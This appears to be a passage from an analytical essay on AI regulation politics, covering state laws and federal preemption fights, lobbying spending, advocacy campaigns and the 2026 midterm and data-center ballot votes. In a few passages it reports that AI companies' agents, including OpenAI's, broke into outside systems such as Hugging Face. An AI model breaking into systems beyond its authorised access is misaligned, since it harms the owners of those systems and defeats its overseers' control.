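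Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, became law. Democrats control the state's government, so a letter from the Trump administration would have had less influence there than in Utah. New York Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. These cases are evidence that party control affects whether federal pressure works, but they don't show that Illinois voters wanted regulation more than Utah voters did.

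### Colorado's second thoughts

Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on the suits from xAI and the Justice Department, Broadband Breakfast reports. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the narrower replacement on May 14, 2026.

A lawsuit can lead a state to change a law even if the suit doesn't succeed, because a state that thinks it has even a modest chance of losing may prefer a weaker law that it can keep. Rewriting the law also saves the cost of defending the original. But the suits didn't necessarily cause the change just because they came first. Businesses and state officials could have had other reasons to want a simpler law.

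Colorado's replacement of its 2024 act counts against the idea that bills fail only because American legislatures have so many veto points. Replacing the act required a new bill, so the status quo favored those who wanted to keep the stricter rules, but they still lost. Majorities of Americans say they want more AI regulation, but probably few Coloradans knew which testing duties the new law removed, while the companies that had to carry out those duties knew exactly.

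### The fight over preemption

While states were passing and narrowing AI laws, Republican leaders in Washington tried to stop states from enforcing them. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led an effort to put a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes opposition from state attorneys general, privacy groups and more than 260 state legislators. Groups concerned with children's safety, civil rights and the powers of states also objected.

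On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The 60-vote rule can't explain the defeat, because a budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority, and Republicans, with 53 seats, could have kept the ban without any Democratic votes.

Most of the public sided with the winners, though by a smaller margin than the vote suggests. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 59 percent of voters opposed the ban. Among Republicans, 50 percent opposed it and 31 percent supported it. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety online and had an interest in the result, but even a somewhat smaller majority would have given Republican senators little reason to defend the ban.

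The coalition probably mattered more than the poll. State legislators and attorneys general were defending their own powers, and many of them belonged to the senators' own party. They could tell a senator which state laws the ban would endanger, such as protections for children, and could cause her political trouble in her home state if she ignored them. Once the ban was clearly going to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Senators therefore objected less strongly than the final margin suggests.

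Republican leaders tried again that November, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for support for adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the idea, arguing that 50 sets of state rules would help China catch up. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called it "a poison pill". The attempt failed. *The White House is wrong* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) counts this as the second defeat for congressional leaders on the issue.

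The administration then turned to measures that did not need a vote in Congress. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. The order exempted child safety from its planned preemption, but two months later the White House opposed HB 286, which included child-protection plans.

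In a legislative framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework alone could not override any state law. On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicted with federal regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers in 42 states protested by letter against a House draft for a three-year freeze on state AI laws. In November, members of Congress were still negotiating over preemption in the FRONTIER Act.

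The public's allies therefore won the votes in Congress, but the campaign to preempt state AI laws continued. The executive order and the Utah letter allowed the administration to pursue it without 51 senators. Opponents can organise against a single preemption clause in a budget bill. Letters, lawsuits and threats to funding may be harder to organise against, because they target one state at a time and each may attract little attention elsewhere.

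### Two cases abroad

EU lawmakers have kept the AI Act, adopted in 2024, but postponed its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Supporters of the delay said companies needed technical standards before they could comply, while critics saw a concession to industry. As in Colorado, the delay required new legislation, so the EU's many veto points should have protected the original dates.

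A delay is also harder for voters to judge than a repeal, because the duties remain in the law and politicians can say they still support them. Yet people who encounter a high-risk system between the original dates and the new ones get none of the protection the law was due to give them.

Britain has no frontier AI bill, although there is public support for one. Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto and then won a large majority in the House of Commons, but its government has not brought a bill forward. A British government with such a majority can pass most bills it wants. It faces no presidential veto and no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote rule, so those obstacles can't explain why Britain has no bill.

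AI's low salience among voters is a plausible reason for the delay. If few people choose a party because of AI, a government risks few votes by postponing a promise on it, and ministers who hope that AI companies will invest in the country have a further reason to postpone. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment included Britain, but it did not test whether people who preferred safety-first proposals would vote against a government that delayed safety rules.

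### Does opinion block better than it passes?

One reading of these histories is that public opinion can stop an unpopular measure but can't get a popular one passed. The unpopular ten-year ban on state AI laws failed twice in Congress, but SB 1047 and HB 286 also failed, even though they had public support, as far as polls can show.

Veto points could produce this pattern even if opinion helped popular bills more than it hurt unpopular ones. Suppose a bill must pass five independent stages, with a 65 percent chance at each if opinion has no effect, and that public support adds 15 points to each chance while public opposition subtracts 15.

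| Public opinion of the bill | Chance at each stage | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 50% | 3% |
| No effect | 65% | 12% |
| In favour | 80% | 33% |

In this example, public support raises a bill's chance of becoming law by 21 points, while public opposition lowers it by only nine. But because nearly all unpopular bills fail, and so do two-thirds of popular ones, an observer might wrongly conclude that public opinion can only block bills. A few famous failures can't show whether the public has little influence or bills face many obstacles.

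State officials were also protecting their own authority when they opposed the ten-year ban, and might have fought it even if most voters had been indifferent. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, whichever side the public takes, and HB 286 and SB 1047 show that politicians and companies can use the same veto points to stop bills the public supports.

Public opinion also doesn't reliably block a measure once it no longer needs a new majority in Congress. Trump issued his order even though a ban had failed twice in Congress and polling showed opposition to it. Colorado and the EU both narrowed or delayed rules through ordinary but technical legislation that voters were unlikely to follow. The public seems to have the most influence when a proposal is simple, the vote is visible and organised groups are ready to explain it. All three conditions held for the ten-year ban, but none holds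 for a change to the definition of a large developer.

### Does industry consent decide?

Another reading is that AI laws pass when companies agree to them. The best evidence seems to come from California, where Newsom vetoed the bill that most large developers opposed and signed the one that several accepted. New York also rewrote its law along the lines companies had requested.

Technology companies and their trade groups do not always get the outcome they want on AI bills. The trade groups CCIA and the Chamber of Progress asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 53, but he signed it. Connecticut's SB 5 also became law over CCIA's objections. The technology companies that wanted federal preemption of state AI laws lost in the Senate.

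A looser version of the claim, in which one company's approval counts as industry consent, is almost impossible to disprove, because the industry rarely takes one position and nearly any law will have some company's approval. Anthropic and Musk gave SB 1047 cautious support, and it still failed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while trade groups fought it. Praise after a law passes is also weak evidence of consent, since a company that lost may want to seem cooperative to the officials who will enforce the law. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the RAISE Act, but by then it was the compromise version.

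Companies' influence is easier to see in what the laws contain. California dropped liability and audits, and New York dropped its prohibition on deploying dangerous models, but both kept the duty to publish safety plans. According to Transformer, most of the companies covered by SB 53 already published such documents, though inconsistently. Under the law, a company that breaks its own published policy now risks a fine, but this is less demanding than requiring developers to pass a test.

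OpenAI's campaign over SB 53 also succeeded only in part. In August 2025 the company asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they signed up to certain European or federal arrangements. It did not get this general exemption, but according to Cooley's comparison, the final law lets developers meet its incident-reporting rule with federal reports if the federal standard is at least as strict.

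Officials may also protect companies without much lobbying. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor whose state depends on an industry for jobs and tax revenue has reason to avoid rules that might drive it away. This helps explain why a governor might weaken a bill, but it doesn't explain what happened to HB 286 in Utah, where the decisive objection seems to have come from Washington.

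Public opinion can lead companies to accept regulation. A company that expects voters to demand some law may accept disclosure rules to avoid liability or a ban on deployment. The public would then have helped to get a law passed, and the company would have helped to decide how much it required. Telling these influences apart requires knowing what companies wanted before the bargaining started. In New York the sequence of events is fairly clear. Companies asked for California's wording, Hochul then proposed it, and the bill's sponsors recovered only part of what her proposal removed.

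## Lobbying and advocacy between elections

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. These reports are the most regular record of AI companies' lobbying in Washington between elections. They rarely show which side a company took on a bill, and they don't break down spending by subject.

### What companies spend and what they ask for

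Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying in July–September 2026 than in any earlier quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) puts Meta's spending at $5.9 million. In the table below, Apple's figure comes from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), Google's and Microsoft's from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Amazon's from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

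| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Third | $5.9 million |
| Amazon | First | $4.4 million |
| Google | Second | $3.57 million |
| Apple | Third | $3.1 million |
| Microsoft | Second | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | Third | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | Third | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | Third | $1.53 million |

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, while the three companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but those can't change the sum of figures already filed. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported, which a company's own total normally includes already. If POGO counted the same way each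 time, its growth rates are still useful. It found that the three companies spent 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier.

Anthropic lobbied on the AI provisions of a child-safety bill, on export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, and on a bill to make data-center developers pay for the electricity their buildings use. OpenAI raised copyright, safety oversight and cybersecurity tests for frontier models. It also sought to discuss antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which companies might need to coordinate on safety. Nvidia lobbied on issues including export controls, competition policy and 6G networks.

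Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 and has supported chip export controls that Nvidia opposes, so a lobbying total for the whole industry includes money spent on opposite requests. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies have lobbied as much for industrial policy that supports them as against regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

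Lobbying gives companies a constant presence in Congress. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), more than one for every two members of Congress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

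Some of the industry's campaigning doesn't appear in the companies' filings. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC network Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal rule that would override state laws. That is more than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in their record quarter. The group also sent candidates a questionnaire on AI policy. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* compares this to an earlier cryptocurrency campaign that scored candidates on their support for the cryptocurrency industry.

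### Why spending predicts outcomes poorly

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues tested whether the better-funded side wins. They drew 98 issues at random from those that groups were lobbying on in Washington, interviewed people on the different sides and followed the issues for four years. The side with more money won only about half the time. On roughly 60 percent of the issues, policy didn't change.

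One reason is that rich groups rarely fight only poor ones. A large company may be allied with a small charity and opposed by another large company, as Nvidia and Anthropic are on export controls. Another reason is that groups spend most when they are most worried. For example, a company might face two bills, one with a 20 percent chance of passing and one with a 60 percent chance, and spend $1 million against the first and $5 million against the second. If each million lowers a bill's chance by five percentage points, the first bill ends up at 15 percent and the second at 35 percent. The spending lowered both bills' chances, but the bill the company spent more to oppose is still more than twice as likely to pass.

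AI lobbying may be rising partly because Americans are demanding regulation. Steinhauser told POGO that this is why companies are spending so much. If a strict law passes in 2027 after record lobbying, that won't prove the lobbying had no effect.

Existing policy also reflects earlier contests, so a wealthy industry may have secured favourable rules years before a study begins and need only keep them. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of the status quo have a large advantage. Challengers must get busy officials to take up the issue and then persuade them that a new policy would work, while defenders can often win by raising doubts. Congress has at least 99 AI bills to consider, according to a count that POGO cites, so a committee can easily neglect any one of them.

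Companies that oppose a federal safety law benefit from this advantage, but those that wanted to override state laws had to overcome it. Eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to the watchdog group Issue One. That period included the push for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Kak said the industry lost that fight badly but otherwise had a good quarter, because very little regulation had changed (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper's summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*). Her assessment fits Baumgartner's findings well, but Colorado's narrower replacement law fits them less well because it overturned the status quo.

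### Letters, protests and briefings

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The list is good evidence that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else. But signing takes little effort, and legislators can't tell from the list how many signatories would change their vote. Neither the United States nor Britain has adopted the ban.

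Earlier appeals don't seem to have stirred much public interest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined web searches after prominent statements such as the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Such appeals may still reach officials or journalists.

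In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Employees risk more than other signatories because signing may damage their careers, but they also have more leverage because the companies need their skills. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for the industry to slow down. That month OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge to slow down and suspended training of its leading models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The similar titles suggest that the employees' message had reached executives, though both may have used a phrase already common in the industry. The pause can't be attributed to the letter alone, since the companies had also disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems.

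Protesters can draw attention to a specific complaint. In June 2025 a few dozen supporters of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the training of more powerful AI systems, gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office. They objected that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of its safety tests. That August, about 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter from the group making the same complaint. The protest may have helped to recruit them, but PauseAI might have got the same signatures just by writing to them.

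ControlAI, a campaign group in London, lobbies British parliamentarians individually. Its staff brief them on the risk of losing control of superintelligent AI, then ask them to back a public statement urging the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. By December 2025 more than 100 had backed it, about 7 percent of Parliament's members. This is more impressive than an ordinary petition with as many signatures, because each supporter is a legislator publicly endorsing a specific demand.

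It is harder to tell how many minds the briefings changed, because parliamentarians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse. ControlAI could find out by choosing at random whom to approach first and comparing what the two groups later say and do, much as Zelizer did with briefings in a Southern state legislature. The campaign hasn't achieved its main aim, since the government still has no frontier AI bill.

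### The case against raising salience

Advocates for AI safety disagree about whether to seek more public attention. In *Seductive Salience*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that they should usually avoid it. He expects voters to notice rich AI companies and new data centers long before they can trace AI's effects on their jobs or safety, because those effects spread slowly through a complicated economy. He also expects politicians to fit AI into arguments they already make. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, can present AI as another case of the corporate power he has long attacked.

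Once an AI law is linked to an older grievance, Leicht argues, its prospects depend on how well that link holds and how angry people are about the grievance. A rise in prices could help the law more than a discovery about AI systems. Leicht accepts this drawback for some policies. Large-scale redistribution to workers displaced by AI could never pass quietly, and a coalition that agrees on nothing else can still block a bill. He cites the defeats of the proposed ban on state AI laws, whose opponents ranged from Nashville artists to people who fear human extinction. These opponents disagreed when they had to decide what they wanted instead.

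Leicht thinks frontier safety rules need more precision, because a crude version of a good rule can do harm. Heavy-handed limits on release, for example, might lead developers to use their best systems only inside the company, where the public has less control over them. He therefore wants companies and safety advocates to negotiate such rules away from election campaigns, and suggests that both use political money to keep politicians from taking up the subject for a while. His main cautionary example is a proposal from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Safety advocates helped to interest them in AI, but Leicht considers the resulting proposal incoherent and almost certain to fail.

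Leicht's advice would delay the public's say on a matter most people want regulated, which he admits troubles him. But he argues that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their term, and that voters can judge the result afterwards.

### The case for public anger

*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay posted on an online forum, describes three ways that public hostility could slow unsafe development. First, people with leverage can use it more easily when the public is behind them. Journalists' attacks on monopolies in the early 1900s made it easier for President Theodore Roosevelt to break them up, and a whistleblower today is more likely to come forward if she expects public support. Second, companies make promises to appease the public, and activists, investors and regulators can later quote those promises back to them. Third, companies in an unpopular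 industry have to worry that any state attorney general or city council member might win votes by opposing them, so they may take more care even if each official's attempt fails.

The essay concedes that companies may make empty promises and that anger has sometimes produced bad laws. It also agrees with Leicht that public opinion is better at stopping things than starting them, but sees this as an advantage for anyone who wants AI development to slow down.

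Others argue that companies won't compromise without public pressure. A company that expects to escape regulation altogether has no reason to accept a moderate law. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that without large-scale mobilisation, policy will probably favour the technology industry, as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would also predict. Leicht calls it rational for advocates to draw public attention to the issue if companies refuse to negotiate. He hopes companies will see that a modest law now is better for them than a harsh one later. He also thinks safety advocates need public anger less than anti-tobacco campaigners did, because they already have money and access in Washington.

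Leicht wants advocates to keep AI out of politics, but his plan depends partly on companies expecting a backlash. They will compromise early only if they expect one, and they will be less likely to expect it if advocates succeed. He believes AI's political salience will rise anyway, so advocates can use the threat of a backlash without adding to it. His critics think somebody has to make the threat credible.

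### Which risks mobilise people

Campaigners who want to raise salience have to choose what to talk about. On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Using the maxdiff method, they asked each person 15 times to pick the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk also ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

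Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages about extinction are ineffective. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. A parent can imagine a child becoming dangerously attached to a chatbot much more easily than an AI system taking over the world.

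The experiment measured which messages people found compelling, but not whether they acted on them. In the study's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Jobs could therefore be the most compelling subject without producing the most calls to Congress.

Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Different messages about existential risk might also have scored higher. Because maxdiff only ranks messages against each other, the theme that comes last may still persuade some people.

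The researchers finished their survey nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If they are right that people respond to dangers they can easily picture, such incidents should make messages about losing control of AI more effective. They say the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After* succeeded for this reason, since its audience knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities. Repeating the experiment now would show whether the summer's incidents gave people similar reference points for AI.

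If the ranking still holds, it supports both sides of the dispute. Campaigners know which subjects would make AI more salient, but the voters they attract may want laws about jobs and children rather than misaligned systems. Trippenbach and colleagues expect everyday concerns to create demand for broader safeguards. In Utah, however, the bills on chatbots and deepfakes advanced while the frontier AI bill stalled under White House opposition.

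### Evidence for each side

Leicht's case would be stronger if quiet negotiation produced strict and workable rules. California and New York negotiated their frontier laws before most of the rise in public attention, and companies accepted or praised the results. But New York dropped a proposed ban on releasing dangerous models during the negotiations, and neither final law requires independent audits. These cases show that companies will compromise without a mass movement, but the rules they accept may be mild.

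Federal officials have also acted without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. In June 2026 they used export controls to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The policy analyst Gregory Allen complained that the government was sending what amounted to letters to single companies instead of applying consistent rules to all of them. This approach lets officials act quickly but leaves other developers unsure what standard they have to meet.

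Evidence that AI policy follows unrelated news would also support Leicht's view. The push for stricter chip export controls in November 2026 is a partial example, since it gained strength from a scandal over an alleged personal relationship. But Lau and colleagues report that the scandal involved someone who had worked for Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The scandal may have determined when Congress took an interest, but the problem was older and relevant to the policy.

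If public opinion moves AI regulation, companies and officials should concede more as public attention grows. September 2026 seems to fit that pattern. AI rose among people's priorities in Navigator's polls, and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic over existential risk went viral. President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" early in the month, but on September 29 he signed an accord with AI executives on controls and outside audits. Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. This roughly matched the forum essay's prediction that states would take on an unpopular industry.

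But the accord was voluntary, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month. Companies also lobbied more as attention rose, so they were resisting some rules while making promises about others. AI agents had also broken into outside systems, which gave both the public and the companies reason to change their minds independently of each other.

A better test would compare places where attention to AI rose for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as a dispute over a local data center, with places where it did not rise. If legislators in the first group kept more testing requirements in their AI bills, public attention would have strengthened frontier rules even though it began with another issue. If they instead passed laws on electricity costs and left frontier models unregulated, that would support Leicht's warning.

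## The 2026 American elections and ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected a new Congress after a campaign in which investors and executives from AI companies had spent heavily, and voters in dozens of towns voted directly on whether to restrict data centers. The direct votes are easier to interpret because a vote to ban large data centers shows what the voter wants on that subject, while a vote for a senator also depends on prices, the president and the candidate's party.

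### Two networks with opposite aims

Most of the campaign money devoted to AI came from two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors.

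Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, as Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Each network has a Republican arm and a Democratic arm.

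Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, according to NDTV Profit. Together that is more than $117 million, but Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, found only $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker's figure leaves out races for governor, such as Florida's, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million, but this omission explains little of the gap. Public First's total may also include issue ads, which groups don't always have to report as election spending.

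If the higher figures are right, the side that wanted stricter rules spent slightly more than the side that didn't. Technology money paid for both campaigns, so the midterms are a poor test of whether corporate money can defeat a popular cause. Neither network was among the election's biggest spenders, which included Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million, and the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which spent $166 million.

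### The race Alex Bores lost

The networks' most expensive fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for the US House in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

Bores's side outspent its opponents by nearly two to one and lost, so money alone didn't decide the race. Leading the Future kept Bores, who wrote a state AI law, out of Congress. But the result doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation, because the Democratic nominee, Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The campaign against Bores may still have worked as a warning to other politicians, which is partly how Kovacevich described such spending.

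Leading the Future also lost some of its support by beating Bores. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the primary that Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation, which would have matched one he had already made. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the network's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he would not donate again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

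Sledge found that by late October the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers he interviewed thought the networks had retreated because they had discovered how unpopular AI was. The donors' withdrawal supports that explanation, but the networks also had a tactical reason to spend early. In a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and relatively few people vote in it, so the same advertising budget can reach a larger share of the voters.

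### The Senate race in South Carolina

The main exception to this retreat was in South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, in the last weeks of the campaign. Other reports put the spending at about $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

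Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". The advertising may even have hurt Graham, since it gave Andrews an example of her ties to the industry. But Building the Future stepped in as the seat began to look vulnerable, so Graham was already in trouble before most of the money arrived.

Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where White's list of major spending includes cryptocurrency groups but no AI groups. Republicans could evidently lose conservative states that year without major spending by AI super PACs. Estimating how much Graham's association with data centers reduced her vote would require knowing how she would have done without it, and the results in other states suggest that she might have lost anyway.

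### Why win rates say little about influence

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the figures. Public First won 10 of 17. The difference in win rates, 85 percent against 59, doesn't show that Leading the Future had more influence, because a network can raise its rate by backing candidates who would win anyway.

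Suppose safe candidates have a 95 percent chance of winning, candidates in close races have a 40 percent chance, and neither network's money makes any difference. With the invented mix of races below, both networks would still have about the same records as they actually did.

| Network | Safe candidates | Candidates in close races | Expected wins if money has no effect | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
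| Leading the Future | 40 | 8 | 41.2 | 41 |
| Public First | 5 | 12 | 9.6 | 10 |

The real mix of races was different, but Leading the Future did spend mostly on safe seats in the general election. White has described this as a strategy of backing winners. A group gives fairly small sums to candidates who are nearly certain to win, which earns it some goodwill and raises the win rate it can advertise.

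One way to avoid this problem is to look only at close races. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) examines the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. AI and cryptocurrency groups backed the losing side in nine of them. The groups spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. These sums are provisional because the article's chart gives a lower total than its text.

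These figures are mostly about cryptocurrency. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone, where they failed to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown from winning a Senate seat. AI groups contributed only about $7 million to the losing campaigns, based on White's race-by-race figures. Public First spent nearly $1 million of that in an Alabama primary, supporting a Republican who later lost the general election. The count therefore combines AI groups with opposing goals. Only one of the nine losses, in South Carolina, involved large general-election spending by Leading the Future's allies.

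Restricting the count to close races also doesn't remove the effect of the national swing to the Democrats. Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, which found that most Republicans backed by either network lost. If Republicans lost whether their money came from supporters or opponents of regulation, their party is a more likely reason than their position on AI. A fairer test would compare each candidate with others of the same party, in similar districts, whom neither network supported. Even then, the networks may have chosen candidates for reasons that also affected their chances of winning.

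The same problem affects claims that data centers won the election for Democrats. In Ohio, Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him 50 percent to 45.1. Keith Durkin, who directs a civics institute at Ohio Northern University, said in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that it was hard to attribute candidates' defeats directly to data centers, because voters connect data centers with household bills and taxes. Brown might have won by campaigning on electricity prices without mentioning AI.

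### What the winners did afterwards

The candidates Leading the Future supported didn't always agree with it on AI regulation. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's race for governor, but he then supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries in Congress, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, came closer to the network's position when he stressed innovation and competitiveness.

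Politicians can accept a super PAC's support and still follow their voters, because the super PAC can't get its money back and can only threaten to support someone else next time. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of pro-AI spending. His group shares the voters' view, but Donalds's decision fits what he said.

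Public First had less need to change anyone's mind. One of its top beneficiaries was Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who already co-chaired House Democrats' commission on AI. It also helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. Rutinel made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign and unseated a Republican. If these members now push for strict rules, Public First's money will have mattered only to the extent that it helped them win.

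Donors may also gain influence that doesn't show up in votes. A member who won't publicly oppose a popular bill may still meet a donor's lobbyists about an exemption, or do nothing when a committee chair delays the bill. Leading the Future backed dozens of incoming members of Congress, and slowing a bill doesn't require most of them to share its views.

### The direct votes on data centers

Voters approved restrictions on data centers in 44 local ballot measures and rejected them in one, according to a count by Rosebud Consulting that FOX 2 Detroit reported. The radio station WOWO, relaying reporting from the *Ohio Capital Journal*, gave the same figures and added that votes on two more measures were still being counted, for a total of 47.

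Other counts differ because reporters made them at different times or counted different things. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) listed 41 measures two days after the election, with 40 results against data centers. NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities had voted for restrictions. One city can vote on several measures, as Wilmington, Ohio, did with four separate rezonings.

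Nearly half of the measures were in Ohio, where 21 appeared on ballots in 18 communities, not counting votes to remove officials. Illinois had seven, some only advisory. The rest were in eight other states. One community in Wisconsin, for instance, decided that any development costing more than $450 million would need voter approval.

The unofficial Ohio results come from WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*. Many of the measures set a limit in megawatts, the unit for how much electricity a data center can draw at once.

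| Ohio community | What voters decided | Vote for the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Perry | Developers must post a bond before they get tax incentives, and limit noise | 87% |
| Granville | No data centers | 82% |
| Trenton | No data centers above 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Wilmington | Reverse four rezonings next to a planned data center | At least 79% on each |
| Urbana | No data centers above 7.5 megawatts | 77% |
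| Piqua | No data centers above 25 megawatts | 67% |
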